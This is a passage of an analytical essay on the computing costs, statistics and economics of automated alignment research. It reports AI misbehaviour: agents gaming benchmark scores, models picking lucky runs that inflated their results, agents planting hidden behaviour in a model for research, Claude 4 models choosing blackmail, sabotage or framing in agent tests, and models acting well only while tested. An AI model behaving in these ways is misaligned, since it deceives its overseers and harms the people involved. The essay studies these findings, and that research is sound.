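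More searching also brought diminishing returns. In two larger experiments, twelve agents with eight GPUs each worked for a week on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. On the larger model, the agents found the best acceptable method on the third day, then made 112 more submissions over the remaining 80 hours without finding a better acceptable one. Some methods scored higher but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On the smaller model, one rejected method scored 48 on the combined measure, compared with 21.6 for the best acceptable one.

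Beyond a certain point, raising the benchmark score may do little to improve the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on methods from different parts of the ranking for two of the failures. For prompt injection, the untrained model averaged 8.7 on the ten-point scale of bad behaviour, compared with 2.5 for a middling method and 2.1 for the winner. For deception, the untrained model averaged 7.5, the middling method 5.4 and the winner 5.7, so the winner was no better than the middling method. Four methods per failure are too few to establish a pattern, and the small models may have had little room left to improve. But if the pattern holds, much of the search for methods that beat the middling ones improved the score more than the model's behaviour.

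The agents also did more than run a large volume of experiments. When a training run goes wrong, an automatic search that uses only the score may drop the idea. An agent can read the training logs, notice that the settings made the run unstable, correct them and try again. This takes judgement after an experiment instead of before it. The agents seem to have needed less foresight than a human researcher because a mistake wasted half an hour on one GPU in August, or less than two hours in April.

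### Problems chosen because they have a score

The most serious objection to generalising from these studies is that Anthropic picked problems that suit agents. Anthropic acknowledged this in its April announcement, noting that weak-to-strong supervision has a single objective measure of success, unlike most alignment problems. Bowkis and colleagues place the April work at an early stage of automation, in which people still set the targets and judge what the results mean. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* argues that the future of automated alignment research depends on whether people can find tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback.

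People did a lot of the thinking before either search began. In April they chose the question, the measure and the datasets, and removed patterns that would have let agents score well without solving the problem. The agents still found others. In August, Chen and colleagues flagged 2.4% of 1,601 methods as attempts to game the score, none of which became a reported result. Neither study asked the agents to turn a vague concern into a precise question, so neither contradicts Africa's claim that this is the scarce skill.

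These choices matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues gave agents only one benchmark to improve, the agents' methods barely helped on other benchmarks. A team working on prompt injection closed 71% of the gap on its own benchmark, but its method closed only 2% on a second benchmark meant to measure the same failure and made the model worse on a third (−12%). Chen and colleagues repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods, and all three made progress on their own benchmark. On the benchmarks they hadn't seen, their winning methods changed the average score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents had learned almost nothing about jailbreaks in general from hundreds of experiments, although the same kind of agent produced methods that carried over when people gave it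 three different benchmarks.

A little evidence suggests that agents can take over some of this work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes similar experiments at Arcadia Impact, a research organisation outside Anthropic. In one, four to six agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that later training wouldn't remove it. The score was useless because the agents reached the maximum almost at once. The agents then designed harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. Agents in a second run did much the same, and Arcadia's researchers consider the original run their most successful by far. The researchers still had to check the result themselves, which was hard because the agents' reports had become nearly incomprehensible.

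## How much computing and waiting does an alignment experiment need?

Each training run in the August study took half an hour on one GPU. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article published on the AI platform Hugging Face, assumes a price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. At that price, half an hour costs $1.25. Some other alignment experiments cost tens of millions of times as much.

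### From one dollar to $100 million

A behavioural audit costs about as little as fine-tuning a small model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent questioned fine-tuned models to identify those someone had trained to be harmful. On average, an audit took several minutes and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning it checked had cost $120. Anthropic says its auditing tool, Petri, lets researchers test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work.

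The table gives rough costs, assuming GPU time costs $2.50 an hour. RE-Bench is a set of seven research-engineering problems from METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do.

| Experiment | Cost | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit of one fine-tuned model | $1 | several minutes |
| One fine-tuning run on a small model | $1.25 | 30 minutes |
| One RE-Bench problem, on one to six GPUs | $20 to $120 | up to 8 hours |
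| Search for ways to improve a 72-billion-parameter model, on 96 GPUs | $40,000 | one week |
| Training a frontier model from scratch | $50 million to $100 million | weeks or months |

The last figure is the Hugging Face article's, and the newest models probably cost more.

The GPU costs don't include the agents' thinking, which Chen and colleagues put at about $4 an hour per agent. When an agent fine-tunes a small model on one GPU, its thinking costs more than its experiments. In the week-long search, each agent had eight GPUs that together cost $20 an hour, so the experiments cost five times as much as the thinking.

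Even with small models, training takes only part of each research cycle. If five agents used their full 48 hours and produced about 150 methods, each agent finished one about every 1.6 hours. Reading, writing code, getting it approved and measuring the result took more than an hour of that time. A faster GPU for training would have shortened the cycle by less than a third.

### What has to wait

Audits, repeated trials and rival training methods can all run at the same time, because none of them needs another's result.

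Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal activity, can also be split into parts that run in parallel once the equipment is in place, with different GPUs analysing different layers of the model. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, slightly more than one H200 GPU can hold, so just running it takes two. If each layer produces 8,192 numbers per token (a word or piece of a word), recording one layer over a billion tokens fills about 16 terabytes. But some experiments can't start until others have finished. If a researcher finds a pattern that seems to accompany lying, they then have to alter it and watch what the model does to learn whether it causes the lying.

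Reinforcement learning requires more waiting. A model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Thousands of attempts can run at once, but each new round should use the updated model. Suppose training takes 500 rounds. If each attempt lasts ten minutes, the rounds take about 83 hours. If each lasts eight hours, they take over five months, however many GPUs the laboratory owns. Engineers can start new attempts before the slowest ones finish, but then the model learns partly from attempts made by an older version of itself.

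Laboratories also delay training runs for safety. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs provided evidence about how the model would behave.

An experiment on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, needs at least two models. To test whether removing certain documents makes a model safer, for example, researchers have to train one model with the documents and one without. They can train both at the same time, but the effect may show only after the later stages of training. Training two frontier models this way would cost $100 million or more, so researchers use small models or study checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.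 EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 Pythia models, so anyone can study how a behaviour develops without paying for the training. Testing all 2,464 checkpoints is still expensive, and the Hugging Face article cites a warning that such testing can cost more than the pretraining did.

Watching an agent work for days is slow simply because the agent has to do the work. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives rough figures for an agent's token use: thousands for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. At list prices, reading a billion tokens would cost $15,000 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $100 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, both older models.

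Researchers can't easily save money by stopping tests early. In one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test with a lower token limit would have missed anything a model does near the end.

Using fewer test items saves less on benchmarks that test agents or involve training models than on ordinary benchmarks. The Hugging Face article reports that researchers can cut the cost of some question-and-answer benchmarks 100- to 200-fold and still rank models in nearly the same order. The best saving for agent benchmarks is 2- to 3.5-fold, and there is no general way to cut the cost of benchmarks that involve training models.

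Some failures also show up only when a model is in real use. OpenAI found unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed while monitoring its staff's internal use of a model. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access. Researchers could not have run those evaluations earlier because they did not know what to test for.

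### Why rare failures are expensive

A model that handles a million tasks a day and fails seriously on one in 10,000 would cause 100 serious failures a day. Ruling out such a rate takes far more trials than most benchmarks contain.

If the model fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

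(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about three in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. On one machine, those would take 500 hours if each trial lasts a minute, or 240,000 hours (about 27 years) if each lasts eight hours.

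Ten thousand machines could finish the eight-hour trials in a day, but the total cost would be the same. With one GPU per trial, 30,000 trials cost $1,250 if each takes one minute and $600,000 if each takes eight hours. Agents that use commercial models can cost much more. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each, so 30,000 runs would cost about $55,000. In PaperBench, an agent spends 12 hours trying to reproduce a published machine-learning paper. Each run with OpenAI's older o1 model cost about $400, so 30,000 runs would cost about $12 million.

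These totals assume that the model never fails during the trials. If it fails once, researchers need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. Testing a remedy takes even more trials. Researchers would need roughly 470,000 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a training method has halved a failure rate of one in 10,000.

The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one task are not. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, performance can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed eight times out of eight. If the runs were independent, the second figure would be 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. Success evidently depends on the task, and serious failures probably do too. Suppose the 30,000 trials are 300 runs of each of 100 scenarios. If the failure occurs in some kinds of scenario and never in others,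 the laboratory has effectively tested only 100 cases, and can rule out only that more than 3% of scenarios trigger it. Adding GPUs would help only if a person or an agent also wrote more scenarios.

### Who has the computing power?

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to Superalignment, its team for aligning AI systems much more capable than people. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the company never kept the promise and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, even though the team's total budget never came close to 20%. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune it was unclear whether OpenAI meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. The team received only 1% to 2%, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI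 actually spent*. OpenAI had disbanded the team by May 2024.

In a 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Heath, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had since shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. OpenAI hasn't said how much goes to research. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, a figure unrelated to its old pledge. Most of that computing power is used to catch misbehaviour in running models, not to test new alignment methods.

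The largest AI laboratories could look for rare failures with a small share of their computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In another analysis, Epoch AI put OpenAI's computing power at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. One percent of that, about 17,000 GPUs, could run all 30,000 eight-hour trials in two batches, or 16 hours.

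However, it has to give up other experiments to do so. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that new security rules in August restricted work on Astra, the company's most capable model at the time. Within a week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

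Africa reports second-hand that Anthropic prefers to run ten experiments on weak models rather than one expensive experiment on a big model. This makes sense for screening ideas, as long as the weak models behave enough like the big one.

Outside groups have much less to spend. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, costs over $150,000. The Hugging Face article argues that such prices already exclude many academic groups and even government institutes, and warns that only the companies building the models may be able to test them reliably. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. Africa mentions one group that is spending millions more on computing for safety research. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a million dollars buys 400,000 GPU-hours,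 enough for only one of the eight-hour tests above.

### Why falling prices don't solve this

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the price fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

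If the cost of long agent runs followed the 13-fold trend, the $600,000 test would cost about $46,000 after one year, but it would be run on a different model. Luna matches o3's score on science questions, but it may not lie or disobey at the same rate. Researchers who want to know how o3 behaves still have to run o3, and studying the newest model means paying its current price.

Newer models can also do longer tasks, which take more tokens to observe. In AISI's data, doubling the time a task would take a person raises the tokens an agent needs by roughly 60% to 100%. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a large token budget. For a frontier model, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of cyber task it could usually complete from about two hours to 14. Safety researchers who kept last year's budget would see models complete only the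 shorter tasks.

Training experiments benefit less from this trend, because the trend is in the price of using a finished model. Roodman and Bye find that the price of computing power has fallen only about a sixth as fast, or about 1.5-fold a year if they are comparing exponential rates.

Waiting saves a lot of money. The price of a new level of performance falls by about 66% a quarter at first, so a test might cost 12% as much six months later. But millions of people may be using the model by then, so the laboratory needs the answer before release, when the test costs the most.

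### Faster than chemistry, with a moving subject

Software experiments are still far easier to multiply than chemical ones, since they need no furnaces and researchers can copy a model onto more GPUs within minutes. Researchers can also return an AI experiment to an earlier state, which a chemist can't do with a fired powder. If an agent spends eight hours on a task and deletes a file it was told to protect during the last ten minutes, researchers can restore a copy saved just before those ten minutes and rerun them 1,000 times. This takes 167 hours of running time, while rerunning the whole task 1,000 times would take 8,000.

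But chemists study something that stays the same. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide will mix next year as they did decades ago, so a careful measurement stays useful. AI researchers get the same benefit when they hold their subject fixed. For NAS-Bench-101, researchers used more than 100 years of processor time to train a large set of small neural networks, and published the results. Others could then look up how well a network design worked instead of running comparisons that could each take 100 GPU-hours or more.

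A record of how a commercial model behaves goes out of date much sooner. If a company replaces its best model every four months and a study of rare failures takes three months, the findings describe the current model for only one month. The company can rerun the same code on the next model immediately, but it has to pay for all 30,000 trials again.

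## Can more thinking replace computing power?

A laboratory that can't get more GPUs can still put more thought into each experiment. A factory owner faces a similar choice between hiring workers and buying machines, and economists often describe it with this formula:

Y = [αK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is research output, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is the amount of thinking, whether by people or AI. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much computing power matters relative to thinking. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is near 0, the two inputs are like left and right shoes, where extras of one kind are useless. When σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = K^α L^(1−α).

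The table shows how output changes as the laboratory adds thinking but no GPUs. It starts from K = 1, L = 1 and α = 0.5, which gives an output of 1.

| σ | Thinking × 2 | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the thinking term shrinks towards zero as L grows. This leaves α^(σ/(σ−1)), which at σ = 0.8 is 0.5⁻⁴, or 16. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

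The ceiling also depends on α. If a laboratory divides its budget well, α is roughly the share it spends on computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If computing power accounts for the other two-thirds, the ceiling at σ = 0.8 falls from 16 to about 5.

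Thinking and computing power enter the formula in the same way, so at σ = 0.5, a laboratory with 100 times the GPUs and no extra thinking would also only double its output. So even if the two are complements, either one could be the bottleneck today.

### Two answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ for AI research using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu had no direct measure of research output, so they looked at how the companies' purchases changed with prices. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with σ = 2 should buy 100 times as much of it per researcher, which would raise the ratio of its spending on computing power to its spending on wages tenfold. A company with σ = 0.5 should buy only about three times as much per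 researcher, so that ratio would fall to about a third of its previous level.

Computing power became much cheaper over this period, and the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. These trends gave an estimated elasticity of substitution of σ = 2.58, which would make thinking and computing power strong substitutes.

But a laboratory may need experiments close in size to its largest models, and those have become more expensive. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows 1,000-fold, an experiment that size costs 100 times as much. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on experiments as the price rises evidently can't replace them easily. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in the formula, but the estimate is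 statistically indistinguishable from zero.

If α is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in thinking would raise output about 35-fold under the first estimate of σ, but not at all if σ is zero.

The data are too limited to show which is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computing power over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power at every company, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development computing power and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't affect the estimate of σ, but a change in the ratio over time would.

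The assumption is a bigger problem for the second estimate. Whitfill and Wu defined the number of near-frontier experiments as a constant times the ratio of research computing power to training computing power. Assuming a fixed ratio therefore fixes the number of experiments, which is the input whose effect they wanted to study. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 would imply a ceiling, though a high one, and its margin of error includes 1. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which presents a newer economic model, leaves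 limits on experimental computing power to future research.

### Arguments for substitution

Without good data on AI research, some people use estimates from other industries. One study estimated σ between workers and machines in US manufacturing at about 0.7, which implies a ceiling of five or six when α = 0.5. Writers at Epoch AI used this figure to argue that faster software research alone might not accelerate AI progress for long.

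In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson disputes the comparison. Studies of factories usually cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while AI could increase the amount of thinking by several orders of magnitude. In the table, doubling the amount of thinking raises output 1.33-fold at σ = 0.5 and 1.46-fold at σ = 2, a difference that messy data could easily hide. With 100 times the thinking, output is 15 times as high at σ = 2 as at σ = 0.5.

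Factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be at a company if every employee were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the factory studies provide no evidence about this effect.

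A brilliant researcher could get more useful results from the same GPUs by wasting fewer training runs. If bugs ruin a third of all runs, catching them beforehand gives 1.5 times as many useful results. If half of the remaining runs are clearly failing a tenth of the way through, stopping them then saves 45% of the computing power, enough for 1.8 times as many runs. Together these improvements give 2.7 times as many results, but after that there is no waste of this kind left to remove.

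Researchers could save more computing power by choosing better experiments or making them smaller. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the data, needs about a hundredth of the computing power. Researchers can train several small models, plot how performance improves with size, and extend the curve to predict how a larger model would perform without training it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that people can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could plausibly improve this.

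In Whitfill and Wu's second model, x is how many times less computing power an experiment can use than a full-size one while still letting researchers extrapolate accurately. If a thousandth of the computing power is enough, x is 1,000, and researchers can run 1,000 informative experiments with the computing power of one full-size experiment. Whitfill and Wu keep x constant. But if better thinking increases x, it has the same effect as adding GPUs and raises the limit on output.

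Davidson also argues that research makes algorithms more efficient, so the same GPUs can run more experiments on AI models of a given ability. In Whitfill and Wu's second model this doesn't help, because the largest AI models benefit from the same algorithms, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past decade because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing power. He says progress in algorithms should have slowed if such experiments were essential.

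He concludes that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. With α = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in thinking would raise output six- to tenfold, and the ceiling on that gain would be 32-fold or higher. He calls his article a rough research note and his numbers very tentative.

### When small experiments mislead

Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* identifies a key disagreement about whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If an idea helps only in very large models, even the most careful experiments on small ones won't reveal its value.

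There is some evidence that small experiments understate how much new methods help at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better pretraining algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance 1.5-fold a year at small scale, but 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. Over five years, that would be about 8-fold and 98-fold. A researcher who tested the new methods only on small models would have seen less than a tenth of the benefit at the largest scale, and might have dropped some of the best methods.

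This also weakens Davidson's argument from the past decade of progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a few methods that help more as models grow. Companies could then have kept making progress by applying old discoveries to larger models, even if a shortage of large experiments was already making new discoveries rarer.

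Small experiments sometimes lead to important methods. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, and the record is now under two minutes. METR (2026) notes that Muon, a training algorithm developed for this contest, has since been widely adopted. But METR warns that some changes to pretraining may not show their true effect until a company has spent millions of dollars on computing power.

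Davidson answers that researchers don't need every approach to work. If large pretraining experiments are too expensive, they can improve the software around a model or its training after pretraining. Different kinds of research probably have different values of σ, and a laboratory would shift its effort towards the kinds where thinking helps most. However, Cunningham and colleagues show how such progress can stall. If training consists of two necessary processes that use equal computing power, making one of them 100 times as efficient cuts the total by only about half, as in Amdahl's law.

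Some of the wait also has little to do with how many GPUs a company owns. Chan and colleagues say a frontier training run can take three months or more. Companies can keep improving an existing model in the meantime, and more efficient training could shorten the run, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on the limits of either approach.

### Better models with the same hardware

Tests that give different AI models the same GPUs are more direct evidence than data on company spending. METR gave agents continuous access to four groups of H100 GPUs and asked them to improve a recent record in the NanoGPT speedrun. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but they had selected lucky runs, and their gains disappeared when METR tested the final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

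So with the same equipment, better thinking led to modest progress instead of none. METR estimated very roughly that each 1% improvement took $2,500 of human labour, and that the agents stopped being better value than people once the budget reached $3,000, if not sooner. METR thinks its agents probably ran experiments inefficiently, but doubts that fixing this would have increased their largest speedup.

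People also work faster with a better model. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a fine-tuning program run faster with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold speedup measures human time saved, not computing power.

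Neither test determines σ, because more thinking raises output at first even when σ is low, and these tests can't show whether a hundredfold increase would help much more than a tenfold one. To measure substitution, someone would have to vary both inputs, for example by randomly assigning researchers different models and GPU budgets. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials, and Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

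### Epoch AI's test of invention

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $7,500 at $2.50 an hour, and no internet access. They had to find a new method for training a language model after pretraining, and it had to beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

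Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method but made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%, apparently because Sol copied older techniques. Owen (2026) reports a 2% gain for Fable 5, which is effectively no improvement.

At first sight, this suggests a shortage of ideas. Both models spent some of their GPU time on nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. An agent with a promising idea could have used that time to test it. The result also fits the earlier finding in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* that faster GPUs didn't improve agents' papers.

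Access to the idea wasn't enough either. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently learned about SDPO in training. Astra based its method on a partial version of SDPO and got the highest score of any model, though it still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 also failed to match the original result when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is having them.

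Carrying out an idea also takes thinking. A researcher has to find bugs, choose settings and decide whether a bad result comes from a wrong idea or from faulty code. The test therefore suggests that thinking was the main limit for these models, both in producing ideas and in carrying them out.

This result doesn't rule out a shortage of experiments, because Epoch AI didn't vary the GPU budget. Perhaps Fable 5.1 would have got SDPO working with ten times as many attempts. The comparison is also demanding, since SDPO is a published success. Most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours probably wouldn't invent something as good, and they seldom publish their failures. Even if thinking was the bottleneck in October 2026, σ could still be low, because better models might soon make good use of 3,000 GPU-hours and then need many more.

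### Is alignment research different?

All of this evidence comes from research on making AI more capable or cheaper to train. Alignment research may use computing power and thinking in different proportions, which would change the ceiling in the formula even if σ stayed the same.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPU time makes up about 38% of the combined cost of GPUs and thinking when an agent fine-tunes a small model, and about 83% in the search on a model with 72 billion parameters. These shares give α values of about 0.38 and 0.83. If σ is 0.8 in both cases, unlimited thinking could raise output about 46-fold on the small models but only twofold on the large one. These figures assume that the laboratory divided its spending well, and nobody has measured σ for alignment research. Still, they suggest that extra thinking could be much less useful on larger models.

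Alignment researchers can often audit a frontier model that their company has already trained, or examine its internal activity, without paying for another training run. So Whitfill and Wu's argument about the rising price of frontier experiments applies less to this work than to designing new pretraining methods. It applies fully to research on how pretraining affects a model's behaviour.

Alignment research often lacks a reliable measure of success. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that this favours capabilities research. A model that recognises a safety test can behave well until the test is over, whereas it can't fake a correct program that it is unable to write.

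Evaluation could therefore be a third input to the formula. With equal weights on all three inputs and σ = 0.5, unlimited thinking and computing power would raise output only threefold if evaluation didn't improve. Better thinking might also improve evaluation, which would raise that limit.

Lermen also lists questions that are mainly conceptual, such as what it means for a system to be aligned, or how it should act when the people it serves give conflicting instructions. Computing power for experiments does little to answer them, so α is close to zero and, under the formula, extra thinking can raise output enormously. But people would still have to decide whether an answer is right, usually without an experiment that could show it is wrong.

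## Do results from cheap tests hold for the models that matter?

A small experiment saves computing power only if its result predicts what would happen in a large one. This problem is wider for alignment benchmarks, which researchers use much as drug companies use screening assays. An assay is a quick way to predict how patients will respond to a drug, which is slower and more expensive to observe directly. Researchers use a benchmark to predict how a model trained with a particular method will behave in real use, on tasks that last for days, and after the company has applied the method to a more capable model. A benchmark can predict some of these better than others.

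Researchers have hardly measured any of these correlations. Chen and colleagues compared benchmark scores with Petri audits for only four methods per failure. With four data points, even an observed correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.45 to 0.998. Petri audits are also simulations, so they may share some of the benchmarks' errors.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared a cheap test with a harder one. In the cheap test, a model answers open-ended questions about its values and beliefs. In the harder test, a model handling a fictional organisation's email discovers that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and it fails if it resorts to blackmail. Across a range of experimental models, those that gave better answers also blackmailed less.

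But these models differed mainly in the number of documents they had trained on that discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. If training on more of these documents improves both scores, the correlation might disappear among models trained in other ways. Something similar happened with another cheap test, which measures how well a model remembers the constitution. Scores on this test rose and fell with the other two at first, but reinforcement learning then raised the memory scores without improving the open-ended answers.

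### From small models to large ones

Chen and colleagues' methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large, but one of Wen and colleagues' methods produced no measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4. A 4.7-fold increase takes a model from 3 billion parameters to 14 billion, and a model with a trillion parameters would be about 70 times as large as that.

Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models closer to the ones that matter, mostly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic then used the techniques on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Those models behaved much better than earlier ones, but Anthropic also improved its training data, rewards and training environments over the same period, so it's unclear how much the techniques contributed. Kutasov and colleagues write that they have no systematic evidence on how well the techniques scale.

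A laboratory could get a first estimate of how well results carry over by applying the same 20 methods to a small model and a large one. The estimate would be rough, since with 20 methods, an observed correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results has a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.77.

Anthropic already relies on extrapolation between models when it judges how dangerous its own models are. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe undetected misalignment is unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

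### From short tests to long tasks

The longest Petri audits of Chen and colleagues' small models had five turns, whereas an agent at work may take thousands of steps. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong at one step in 10,000. It would fail in about 0.05% of five-step tests, but in 63% of tasks with 10,000 steps. If every step carried the same risk, a laboratory could calculate the failure rate on long tasks by running enough short tests. That calculation would be wrong if the risk grew during a task, for instance because the agent had run into obstacles or found a password it could misuse.

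Anthropic has already seen chat-based safety training fail to carry over to agents. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. This had been enough when people mostly chatted with models, but the Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail when tested as agents. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the gap in the safety training, rather than to other training that had accidentally encouraged bad behaviour.

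Kutasov and colleagues closed part of the gap with a fairly superficial change to short exercises. They took ordinary chat exercises, added descriptions of tools that the model never needed, and varied the background instructions. Models trained on this mixture improved faster on tests of agent behaviour, such as the blackmail one, by a small but significant amount. These tests don't last for days, so they can't show whether the improvement would hold on tasks that do.

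### From known failures to unknown ones

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether fixing a known failure fixes others. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and averaged its misbehaviour over three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Size, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | – | 22% |
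| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour did little by themselves, even though they closely resembled the tests. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning worked much better. In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the examples never show the model resisting temptation.

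The last two training sets look equally good on these three tests, so a laboratory with no other tests couldn't have known which was better. But in separate automated audits, the model trained on advice had the best overall result, while training on the similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on cases that resemble the test, because this makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

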